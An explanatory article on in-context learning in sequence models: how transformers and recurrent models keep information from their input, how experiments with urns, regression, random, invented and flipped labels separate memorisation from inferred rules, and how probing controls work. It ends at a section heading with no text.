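# How sequence models learn from their context, and how researchers tell this from memorisation

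## What in-context learning is, and where a model can keep what it has read

A trained sequence model does in-context learning whenever it uses earlier parts of its input to improve its later predictions, without changing its weights. The term came into wide use after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented the language model GPT-3. Given a few worked examples in its prompt (the text a user supplies), GPT-3 could translate, do small sums or unscramble words.

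A model can answer a prompt correctly without learning anything from it. For example, a language model will probably complete "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest". The prompt doesn't contain the city's name, which the model learned in training and stored in its weights. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models bare prompts of this kind, and the models with at least 1.4 billion weights completed at least 85 per cent of the capitals correctly.

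A prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) has a dozen lines, each with a short sentence, an arrow and an invented label. A line about cold soup and a rude waiter ends in "bar"; a line about an evening with old friends ends in "foo". The last line, about not wanting to go back to a place, stops at the arrow, and the model supplies "bar". When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt but kept the sentences the same, the right answer changed to "foo", and the model's preference changed with it. The weights were the same both times, so the pairing of label and meaning must have come from the prompt, not from training.

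### From tokens to predictions

A sequence model takes a series of items, called tokens, and predicts the next one. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words. In a small experimental model they may be numbers or the states of a random process. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers in its formulas, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token at every place in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. This lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, measured in nats. A loss of 0 means the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and a loss of 2 nats means a probability of about 0.14. After training, the weights stay fixed. Using the model means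 running a forward pass, which computes next-token probabilities from the input and the weights. The intermediate results of this computation, called the model's internal states, depend on the input. A model can therefore keep information in its weights and its internal states, but only the internal states can hold something that first appeared in the prompt.

Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one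 layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read, unless some layer removes it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a_{i,k}^{l}$ is the output of the $k$-th attention head in the layer, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward block (also called an MLP). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

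The feed-forward block is a small network that works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another. It cannot see the rest of the sequence. Attention can. From the residual stream at each position, an attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using three matrices fixed in training. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions so far, and returns a weighted mix of their values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

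$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the products from growing with the length of the vectors, which would push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights and make training hard. Suppose a query scores 3 against one earlier key and 0 against two others. The softmax gives the matching position a weight of 0.91 and the others about 0.045 each, so the head mostly copies the value stored at the match. In a language model a mask gives all later positions a weight of zero, since a model that could look ahead would have nothing to predict.

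Attention is the only way one position in a transformer can affect another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is reproduce the statistics of adjacent pairs in its training text, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It stores these associations in its weights during training, which is called in-weights learning, but it does no in-context learning.

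### Memory that grows and memory of fixed size

Because positions attend only backwards, later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier positions. Software for running transformers therefore computes these once and stores them in the key-value cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the cache's size for a sequence of $s$ tokens as $2\,L\,n_{kv}\,d_h\,s\,w$ bytes, where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d_h$ the length of each key or value, and $w$ the number of bytes per number. The factor of 2 counts both keys and values. For Meta's language model Llama-3-70B, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes, on top of 140 gigabytes for the weights. The cache is a memory in a fairly literal sense, since every token read adds entries that any later query can look up directly.

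Recurrent models work differently. They carry a single hidden state along the sequence and compute each new state from the previous one and the current token, so that whatever the model is to use later has to fit into a state whose size never changes. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, show how close the two designs are. Drop the softmax from attention (and the scaling), and the output at position $t$ becomes

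$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^{\top} k_i)\, v_i = S_t^{\top} q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The model no longer needs the separate keys and values, only the running sum $S_t$, a matrix whose size stays the same however many tokens the model reads. However, the stored values can interfere with each other. A query equal to one stored key returns that key's value plus a share of every other value whose key overlaps with it, and a $d$-dimensional space can hold at most $d$ keys that don't overlap.

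Lindqvist and Orvieto tested how much a fixed-size state can hold by training small models on lists of random key-value pairs and then asking for the values back. They drew keys and values independently for each list, so the models could not have memorised the pairings in their weights. Their simplest fixed-state design recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state when the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made comparatively little difference. A state the size of one layer's in a real language model can hold many pairs. At that size, one layer of a variant called DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs after dedicated training.

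Ordinary language-model training does not bring all of this out. In models of about 340 million parameters, the researchers looked at rare words that appeared for a second time after the same preceding word, at least 512 tokens later. On these words, the fixed-state models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the transformer's. The gap was at most 0.20 nats when the preceding word was different. A failure to recall can therefore mean that the state had no room for the information, or that training never taught the model to retrieve it. *Key-Value Means* (2026) describes an intermediate design between the recurrent model's constant state and the transformer's full cache, with a compressed memory that can grow with the square root of the sequence length.

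### A stored answer, a stored task and an inferred rule

A model asked for the capital of Hungary normally answers from its weights, but the context can override this stored answer. Fouilhé and colleagues ran tens of thousands of prompts that first state a false capital, for instance London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. The models gave the memorised capital in about 30 per cent of cases on average, and larger models tended to do so more often. Unrelated text between the false statement and the question also affected the results. In one model of 2.8 billion parameters, about 128 tokens of prose about plant cells raised the share of answers taken from the context from 29 to 93 per cent, while in several other model families such filler lowered it. Small models sometimes followed the context because they had no stored answer.

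In task retrieval, the context indicates which of the tasks already stored in its weights a model should perform. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then gives "goodbye" and a blank. Without the pairs, nothing in the prompt would indicate that the answer should be in French. But the pairs don't contain the French for "goodbye", so the model has to get it from its weights.

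With the "foo" and "bar" prompt, the model has to get the rule from the context. If it detected only that the task was labelling, it would have no way to choose between the labels.

Task retrieval and an inferred rule can look the same in a model's output. If the labels in the prompt are "positive" and "negative", a model may get the last one right because it used the examples or because it has met sentiment labelling many times before. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets. In one condition they drew the example labels at random, so the pairing of inputs and labels carried no information and only retrieval could help. With eight such examples, the smallest GPT-3 model still beat guessing by around 10 percentage points, and neither more examples nor larger models improved much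 on that. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt. Accuracy started low and rose with model size and number of examples; at 16 examples the largest GPT-3 model did as well as with the true labels in plain words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), whose standard unrelated labels were "foo" and "bar", likewise reports that small models lose more accuracy than large ones when unrelated labels replace the natural ones.

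When a model infers a rule from its context, the weights supply the procedure. Lampinen and colleagues give a very simple example, in which a network trained to take in a vector, wait, and reproduce it can do the same with vectors that never occurred in training. The skill of storing and reproducing is in the weights, and only the particular vector is new. Researchers call this meta-learning, in which a slow outer loop (training) produces a fast inner loop (what happens within one input). Brown and colleagues called the inner loop "in-context learning" and deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task there or recognises one it learned in training.

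The stored part can be substantial. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) altered text-classification tasks in two ways and gave them to LLaMA2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta. When they changed only the labels, the model's average score rose above 80 per cent, where guessing gives 41. When they kept the labels but passed the input text through a fixed transformation, so that it no longer read as normal language, the score stayed near or below chance however many examples they supplied. The two altered tasks have the same underlying structure, so a general-purpose learner should have managed both. Li and colleagues infer that the model combines skills it already has, here judging the sentiment of a sentence and then renaming the verdict. The scrambled task was hard, but a simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples still beat guessing, with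 a score of about 50 per cent, while the language model did not. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that, in their own result, mapping new labels onto old concepts might count as an advanced form of recognition.

It is difficult to tell whether a pretrained language model is learning a task from its context or recalling it from training, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in its training text. With a small model, researchers can choose the training tasks themselves. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Such a transformer can predict the next state by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and using that chain's transition probabilities, which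 are stored in its weights. It can also count how often each state follows each other state in the sequence, which works even for chains that were not in the training data. Identifying the chain takes a shorter sequence than counting does, but it requires the weights to store every training chain. Counting requires only the counting procedure, which the model also learns in training.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives the ideal versions of these strategies general names. The memorising predictor assumes that the sequence comes from one of the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor assumes that it comes from a task drawn afresh from the whole distribution of possible tasks. "Memorising" here covers both what the literature calls in-weights learning in classification experiments, where the weights store labels for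 particular items, and what it calls retrieval in sequence experiments, where the weights store whole tasks and the context selects one.

### Two ways of measuring it

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two common meanings of "in-context learning". Brown and colleagues used it to mean few-shot performance, which is how often a model gets a new case of a task right after seeing some examples in its prompt. The other meaning goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which reports that a model's loss falls along the context, roughly as a power of the token's position. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues measured this with a score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model gains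 more from what it has read.

Both measures fit the broad definition, but one can improve without the other. In ordinary text, loss probably falls along the context mostly because names recur, the topic settles and phrases repeat, which has little to do with worked examples. Lists of sentences with invented labels are rare, so a model could become much better at them while its average loss at the 500th token barely changed. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two measures depend on largely different attention heads. Neither measure can distinguish retrieving a known task from inferring a new rule. A few translated words raise few-shot accuracy, and a page of French lowers the loss on the next page, even if the weights already held everything except the choice of language.

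## Testing for memorisation from a model's predictions alone

Suppose researchers train a small model on draws from two urns of red and blue balls, one 80 per cent red and the other 80 per cent blue. Each training sequence comes from a single urn, and every ball goes back before the next draw. After training, the researchers show the model a sequence of 60 red and 40 blue balls and read off its probability that the next ball is red. A model that stored the two urns and picks the better match will give 0.80, while one that counts the balls in the sequence will give about 0.60. These values are far enough apart that researchers can tell from one prediction which strategy the model's behaviour fits.

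### The two ideal predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues write the memorising predictor as a sum over the training tasks:

$$M(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \mathcal{T}_{\text{train}}} p(w \mid s_{1:i-1})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1})$$

Here $s_{1:i-1}$ is the sequence so far, $s_i$ is the next item, $w$ is a task, and $f_w$ is the probability of the next item under that task. In the urn example, $w$ is the share of red balls. The factor $p(w \mid s_{1:i-1})$ is the task's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the sequence so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the task's probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the sequence under that task.

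The generalising predictor has the same form, but its prior covers the whole distribution of possible tasks, so an integral replaces the sum:

$$G(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1}) = \int p(w \mid s_{1:i-1})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1})\, dw$$

Each red ball is four times as probable under the mostly red urn as under the mostly blue one, and the reverse holds for each blue ball. The 40 blues therefore cancel 40 of the reds. The remaining 20 reds give odds of $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one, in favour of the mostly red urn, so the memorising predictor gives a probability of 0.80 that the next ball is red. The sequence would be some 35,000 times more probable under an urn with 60 per cent red balls than under the mostly red urn, but the training data contained no such urn, so the memorising predictor gives it a prior of zero.

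If every share of red balls is equally probable beforehand, the generalising predictor gives

$$\frac{\int_0^1 w \cdot w^{60}(1-w)^{40}\,dw}{\int_0^1 w^{60}(1-w)^{40}\,dw} = \frac{60+1}{100+2} = \frac{61}{102} \approx 0.60$$

This amounts to counting, with one imaginary ball of each colour added at the start.

The test only works on sequences where the predictors disagree. After 80 red and 20 blue balls, they put the probability that the next ball is red at 0.80 and 0.79, but after 50 of each, both put it at exactly 0.50.

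### Where the method came from

Researchers first made this kind of comparison on linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$. Each $x$ was a random vector of eight numbers, and $y$ was $w^{\top}x$ plus noise. The hidden vector $w$ stayed the same within a sequence, and the model's task was to find it. For each model, the researchers drew a fixed set of $m$ values of $w$ from a normal distribution and trained the model only on those.

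Both ideal predictors have exact formulas here. The memorising one estimates the hidden vector as a weighted average of the training vectors:

$$\hat{w}_M = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the squared error that the training vector $w_i$ makes on the pairs so far, added up over the pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A training vector that fits the pairs badly has a large $E_i$ and gets almost no weight. The generalising one is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the pairs while keeping the estimated vector from growing too large:

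$$\hat{w}_G = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and targets so far and $I$ is the identity matrix. No training vector appears in this formula.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors matched those of the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, but its training loss was somewhat higher than it could have been.

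Raventós and colleagues also varied the number of training sequences while keeping the number of tasks the same. For their main model, extra training favoured memorising up to a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above that threshold, it made the predictions more like ridge regression, even though the tasks were the same. For a smaller model, the threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

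Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had memorised the tasks imprecisely. They compared it with a blurred memorising predictor, which stored each task as a small cloud instead of a point, and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They also tested vectors between two training vectors. At the midpoint, a model with $2^5$ training tasks did as poorly as the memorising predictor, while a model with $2^{15}$ did as well as ridge regression.

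### Three settings and one scale

Wurgaft and colleagues applied the comparison to urns, linear regression and classification, using small transformers trained on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. Their urn experiments used 8, 12 or 16 kinds of ball.

In the classification setting, the model received noisy versions of items, each labelled 0 or 1, and then had to label one more noisy item. The memorising predictor compares the new item with every item in the training data and uses their stored labels. It uses neither the context nor task retrieval. The generalising predictor compares the new item with the items in the sequence and copies the labels of the closest ones.

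To place a trained model $h$ between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues used a relative distance:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)} + 1\right)$$

The function $d$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. For regression, it is based on squared differences. For urns and classification, it is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A relative distance of 0 means the model behaves like the generalising predictor, and 1 means it behaves like the memorising one.

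In the earlier example of 60 red and 40 blue balls, with the plain difference in probability as the distance, a model that gives 0.65 for red is 0.05 from the generalising predictor and 0.15 from the memorising one, so its relative distance is 0.25. But a model that always gives 0.50, whatever it has read, gets a relative distance of 0, a perfect score for generalising. This can happen because the measure assumes that the model lies on the line between the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and found that the assumption occasionally fails, for instance early in regression training, when a model may give the same answer to every input. They clip relative distances to the range from 0 to 1 and also report the absolute distances, which would show when a model resembles neither predictor.

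In all three settings, models trained on few tasks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on many ended up close to the generalising one. At intermediate task diversity, such as 64 regression tasks or 256 urns, models first came close to the generalising predictor, but with further training they moved towards the memorising one and their performance on new tasks got worse again. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the effects of task diversity and training time to a trade-off between a predictor's loss and its complexity.

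Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. In their own regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the model moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one, so the relative distance kept rising. A model can therefore drift towards memorisation even while its distance from ridge regression shrinks. However, 512 tasks is far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured, and the models and noise levels also differed. It remains unclear whether a model trained on $2^{15}$ tasks would eventually memorise them.

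### Random labels in pretrained language models

Without a list of the training tasks, researchers can't write down the memorising predictor for a pretrained language model. Instead, they change the prompt in ways that should affect the model's predictions differently depending on whether it is recalling a stored answer, recalling a stored task or inferring a rule.

One such change is to give the examples random labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, using up to 26 datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, with labels drawn at random from the dataset's possible labels. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and usually stayed well above the level without examples.

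As with the random labels of Pan and colleagues, the accuracy that remains can't come from an inferred rule, which leaves stored answers and stored tasks as possible sources. Comparing the result with that of a prompt without examples helps to separate these, since any gain must come from something else in the examples, such as the topic, the format or the list of possible labels. Min and colleagues tested the effect of the list by replacing the labels with random English words. Scores fell by a further 5 to 16 points when they asked for the label directly.

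*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports on two models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, that partly or wholly replace attention with a fixed-size state. Both did only marginally better with correct labels in the prompt than with random ones. Yet when the researchers consistently swapped the correct label for a wrong one, both models learned the new pairing from the prompt. The models could therefore infer a rule, but correct examples add little if the weights already supply the right label.

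Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label result in models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, but also found a kind of wrong label that badly impairs their predictions. The prompts paired short descriptions of animals with "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the six models labelled at most 12 per cent of dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the examples had a balanced mix of labels. Liu also drew the labels from five nonsense words, including "vex" and "orb". The four models tested this way gave these words a combined probability of 42 to 67 per cent, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent.

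The models evidently read the set of permitted answers from the prompt, even when they can't use the pairing. Liu considers this inconsistent with the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over hidden tasks. That seems too strong, because if every line so far has ended in one of five odd words, it is reasonable to expect the next line to end in one of them too.

### Invented and flipped labels

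When researchers assign invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" afresh for each prompt, the model cannot answer by recalling a stored answer or by retrieving the complete task, labels included. It could still retrieve part of the task and take only the new label names from the context, as Li and colleagues suggested.

How well a model does with such labels depends on the task. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. With unrelated labels, Google's PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did well. The largest models could also do an artificial linear classification task, in which the labels don't stand for any concept the models already know.

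Flipped labels are a harder test. The examples call good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", but researchers still mark the answers against the true labels. Accuracy stays above 50 per cent if the model answers from memory or retrieves the ordinary task of judging sentiment, and falls below 50 per cent if it follows the examples. Accuracy well below 50 per cent therefore rules out both stored answers and retrieval of the ordinary task. It doesn't rule out a stored habit of giving the opposite answer, which the model may have learned from word games or sarcasm in its training text.

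The 2023 study that used "foo" and "bar" also gave the first broad results on flipped labels, with 16 examples per class. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, even at the largest size. The PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, but versions with extra training on instructions did not fall below chance. That training also improved performance with invented labels, so it seems to have strengthened both the ability to learn a new pairing and the tendency to rely on the labels' familiar meanings.

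Later work on smaller open models mostly agrees that flipped labels are difficult. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the default ones. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that the model had severe difficulty with a reasoning task where it must answer "No" if a series of steps leads back to the start. Fine-tuning on such examples worked much better than putting them in the prompt.

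Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels to match examples in the prompt. The main evidence, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is weaker than it looks, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4 per cent on a set of film reviews, against 92.5 per cent with correct examples, so about half of its answers followed the prompt. On sentiment tasks, a single flipped example lowered the model's accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy might have kept falling with more than eight examples, which the paper did not test.

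More recent evidence shows that a model of this size can follow changed labels under favourable conditions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort political texts into categories. The prompt contained a written definition of each category and the 8 to 20 labelled texts most similar to the one being sorted. The researchers reassigned every definition to a different label but at first left the labels on the example texts unchanged. Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, hardly followed the new scheme, scoring about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers also relabelled the example texts to match, the scores rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

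The examples clearly had a strong effect on the answers. But they were very similar to the text in question, and the prompt gave the same new rule twice, which makes the task easier than Krishna Kumar's. Together, the experiments suggest that whether a model follows flipped labels depends on the number and similarity of the examples and on how the model was trained, as well as on its size.

### Contaminated test data and new tasks

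A model may have seen the test texts in training even if researchers change the labels. If a test dataset was on the web when a developer collected the training text, the model may have memorised its questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. They check for it by searching the training text for test items, if they have access to that text, or by comparing the model's results on datasets from before and after the text was collected.

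Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Illusion or Algorithm?* and cite contamination levels of 1 to 45 per cent across widely used benchmarks. They also cite Li and Flanigan (2024), who found that models do surprisingly well on datasets older than their training data, and Golchin and colleagues, who found that performance correlates strongly with memorisation where in-context examples help.

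A test that finds no sign of memorisation rules out only stored answers. A film review from this morning can't be in the training text, but that text contains many examples of judging the sentiment of film reviews. Searching the training text for test items isn't conclusive either. Niu and colleagues point out that with billions or trillions of tokens, one can't completely rule out that a test item is there, even when the whole collection is public.

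They therefore built tasks out of randomly chosen tokens, which are practically certain not to occur in any training text. They ran 1,000 examples of each task on Pythia, a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and on several Llama models. In the copying task, a random pattern appears, some other random tokens follow, and the pattern begins again; the model has to supply its last token. A harder version has different random tokens inserted into the pattern each time. In the feature task, the label of a line depends on which of two tokens it contains. In the position task, the answer is always the token at a certain place in a list of four. The accuracies of three Pythia models, in per cent, were as follows:

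| Task | 160 million parameters | 410 million | 12 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copying a pattern of 10 tokens | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| The same, with 10 random tokens inserted | 8.7 | 45.2 | 70.7 |
| Feature, no distracting tokens | 55.2 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Feature, 10 distracting tokens | 37.1 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| Position, first of four | 21.4 | 61.9 | 77.8 |
| Position, second of four | 2.8 | 12.8 | 22.4 |
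| Position, last of four | 16.2 | 62.6 | 90.1 |

Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters copied correctly in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. This rules out stored answers but not task retrieval, because ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, and a language model has surely learned in training to repeat a pattern. The feature task is better evidence of an inferred rule, since only the examples connect a token with its label. With ten distracting tokens, however, the largest Pythia model was right only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two labels.

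Niu and colleagues also found that copying worked less well with rare tokens. They had no counts of how often each token occurs, so they used its position in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens generally come first. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between this position and accuracy was −0.76. Across the larger models, the correlation was about −0.95 when copying first appeared, early in training. It then weakened to about −0.7 and stayed there through further training, and using a larger model did not remove it either.

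They conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but is not a symbolic algorithm that works the same on any token. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that copying was such an algorithm. The measure of rarity is rough, though. Whole words gave better results than any range of the vocabulary, even the one with the most common tokens, so it may matter whether a token is a word or a fragment. The model may also have learned less useful vectors for tokens that seldom appeared in its training data, so poor copying of rare tokens does not mean that it has memorised the common sequences.

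Two further tasks required both the context and stored knowledge. In one, the models had to translate common words after seeing translated pairs. In the other, the prompt swapped the capitals of two countries and asked for the second country's new capital, which the prompt did not name. Translation improved gradually with training and model size, while performance on the swapped capitals fluctuated. Because both tasks require stored facts, success on them can't rule out memory, but it can show that a model combines those facts with an instruction or pattern in the prompt.

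### When different mechanisms give the same predictions

Mishra and colleagues note that a model's agreement with a set of labels does not show how the model produced its predictions. They tried a simple alternative to the language model, a vote that gives each text the most common label among the examples similar to it. On two of their three datasets, the vote achieved 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement that the examples had given Mistral-7B. The language model may have worked out what the categories had in common, or it may have done something close to the vote.

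The same problem arises in small models, where researchers can calculate both ideal predictors exactly. Suppose the training data had contained 99 urns instead of two, with the share of red balls rising from 1 to 99 per cent in steps of one percentage point. After 60 red and 40 blue balls, the memorising and generalising predictors would both give red a probability of 0.598, to three decimal places. One model could store all 99 urns and weigh them against each other, while another kept only a count of each colour. Their predictions on this sequence would be practically identical, even though their internal states held quite different information.

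## Reading internal states and changing them: what each can prove

Researchers have to examine the models' internal states to distinguish the model that stores 99 urns from the one that only counts balls. They can decode information from the states with a probe, or change the states and see what happens to the output.

### How probing works

Suppose the researchers want to know whether a model keeps track of the number of red balls. They run it on several thousand sequences and record the residual stream $h$ at one layer and position, along with the true count. On part of these data they fit a linear probe,

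$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}h + b$$

choosing the vector $w$ and the number $b$ that bring the estimate $\hat{y}$ closest to the true counts. The model's own weights stay as they are. The researchers then test the probe on data they kept back. For in-context learning, they should keep back whole tasks, here every sequence from certain urns. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognising an urn and giving its typical count.

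Even a perfect score would not show which of the two models they have. After $R$ red and $B$ blue balls, the log odds between an urn with a share $p$ of red balls and one with a share $q$ are

$$R\ln\frac{p}{q} + B\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is a linear function of the two counts. A linear probe can therefore recover the odds between any two urns from a state that holds only the counts. It can also recover the counts from a state that holds the log odds of several urns.

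### Controls for probes

A probe's accuracy can also come from the probe itself or from a pattern in the data. The simplest check is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again, which should reduce its accuracy to that of guessing. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, did this with a language model that discussed multiple-choice options before answering. Their probe predicted which option the model would mention next. With shuffled labels it was still right 42.6 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. This happened because models tend to discuss options in order, and they did not count that experiment as evidence.

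Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a different check. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The idea is that a probe can only learn these labels by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

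$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may simply be good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on parts of speech than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, although the paper's other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The control's random labels depend on which word is present, and a model's states usually hold that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control.

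For sequence models, the control should preserve whatever else the probe might exploit, such as position. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state from a written chain of reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when researchers copy it into a run without the reasoning. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control on AUROC, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

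Two further baselines show how much the trained model contributes. One is a model of the same design with random weights. A probe may decode a good deal from it, because it still passes a scrambled version of its input from layer to layer. The other is the raw input. If a probe does as well on the tokens themselves, the model has added nothing that the probe can detect.

An entirely new environment is a stricter test. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to navigate mazes in which it received each place as a list of ten random numbers. The test mazes used only new lists, so neither the model's weights nor a probe fitted on other mazes could contain a link between one of these lists and a place.

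A probe sometimes decodes something other than what its name suggests. On a reasoning puzzle, Han and colleagues could decode a model's final answer in 85.7 per cent of cases one token before the model wrote it, but in only 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before. They then probed states just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe decoded that candidate with 96.6 per cent accuracy, while another decoded the final answer with 22.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 18.6 per cent for guessing. Much of what looked like a decision was probably preparation for the next word. In another model answering exam questions, however, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option.

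A low score also needs a control, because the probe may be too weak. Han and colleagues tested for this by adding a known signal for the right answer to the first model's states. Adding it at a tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1 to 31.7 per cent. The probe can therefore detect that signal, though the model could represent the answer in some other form.

### Why decodable information may go unused

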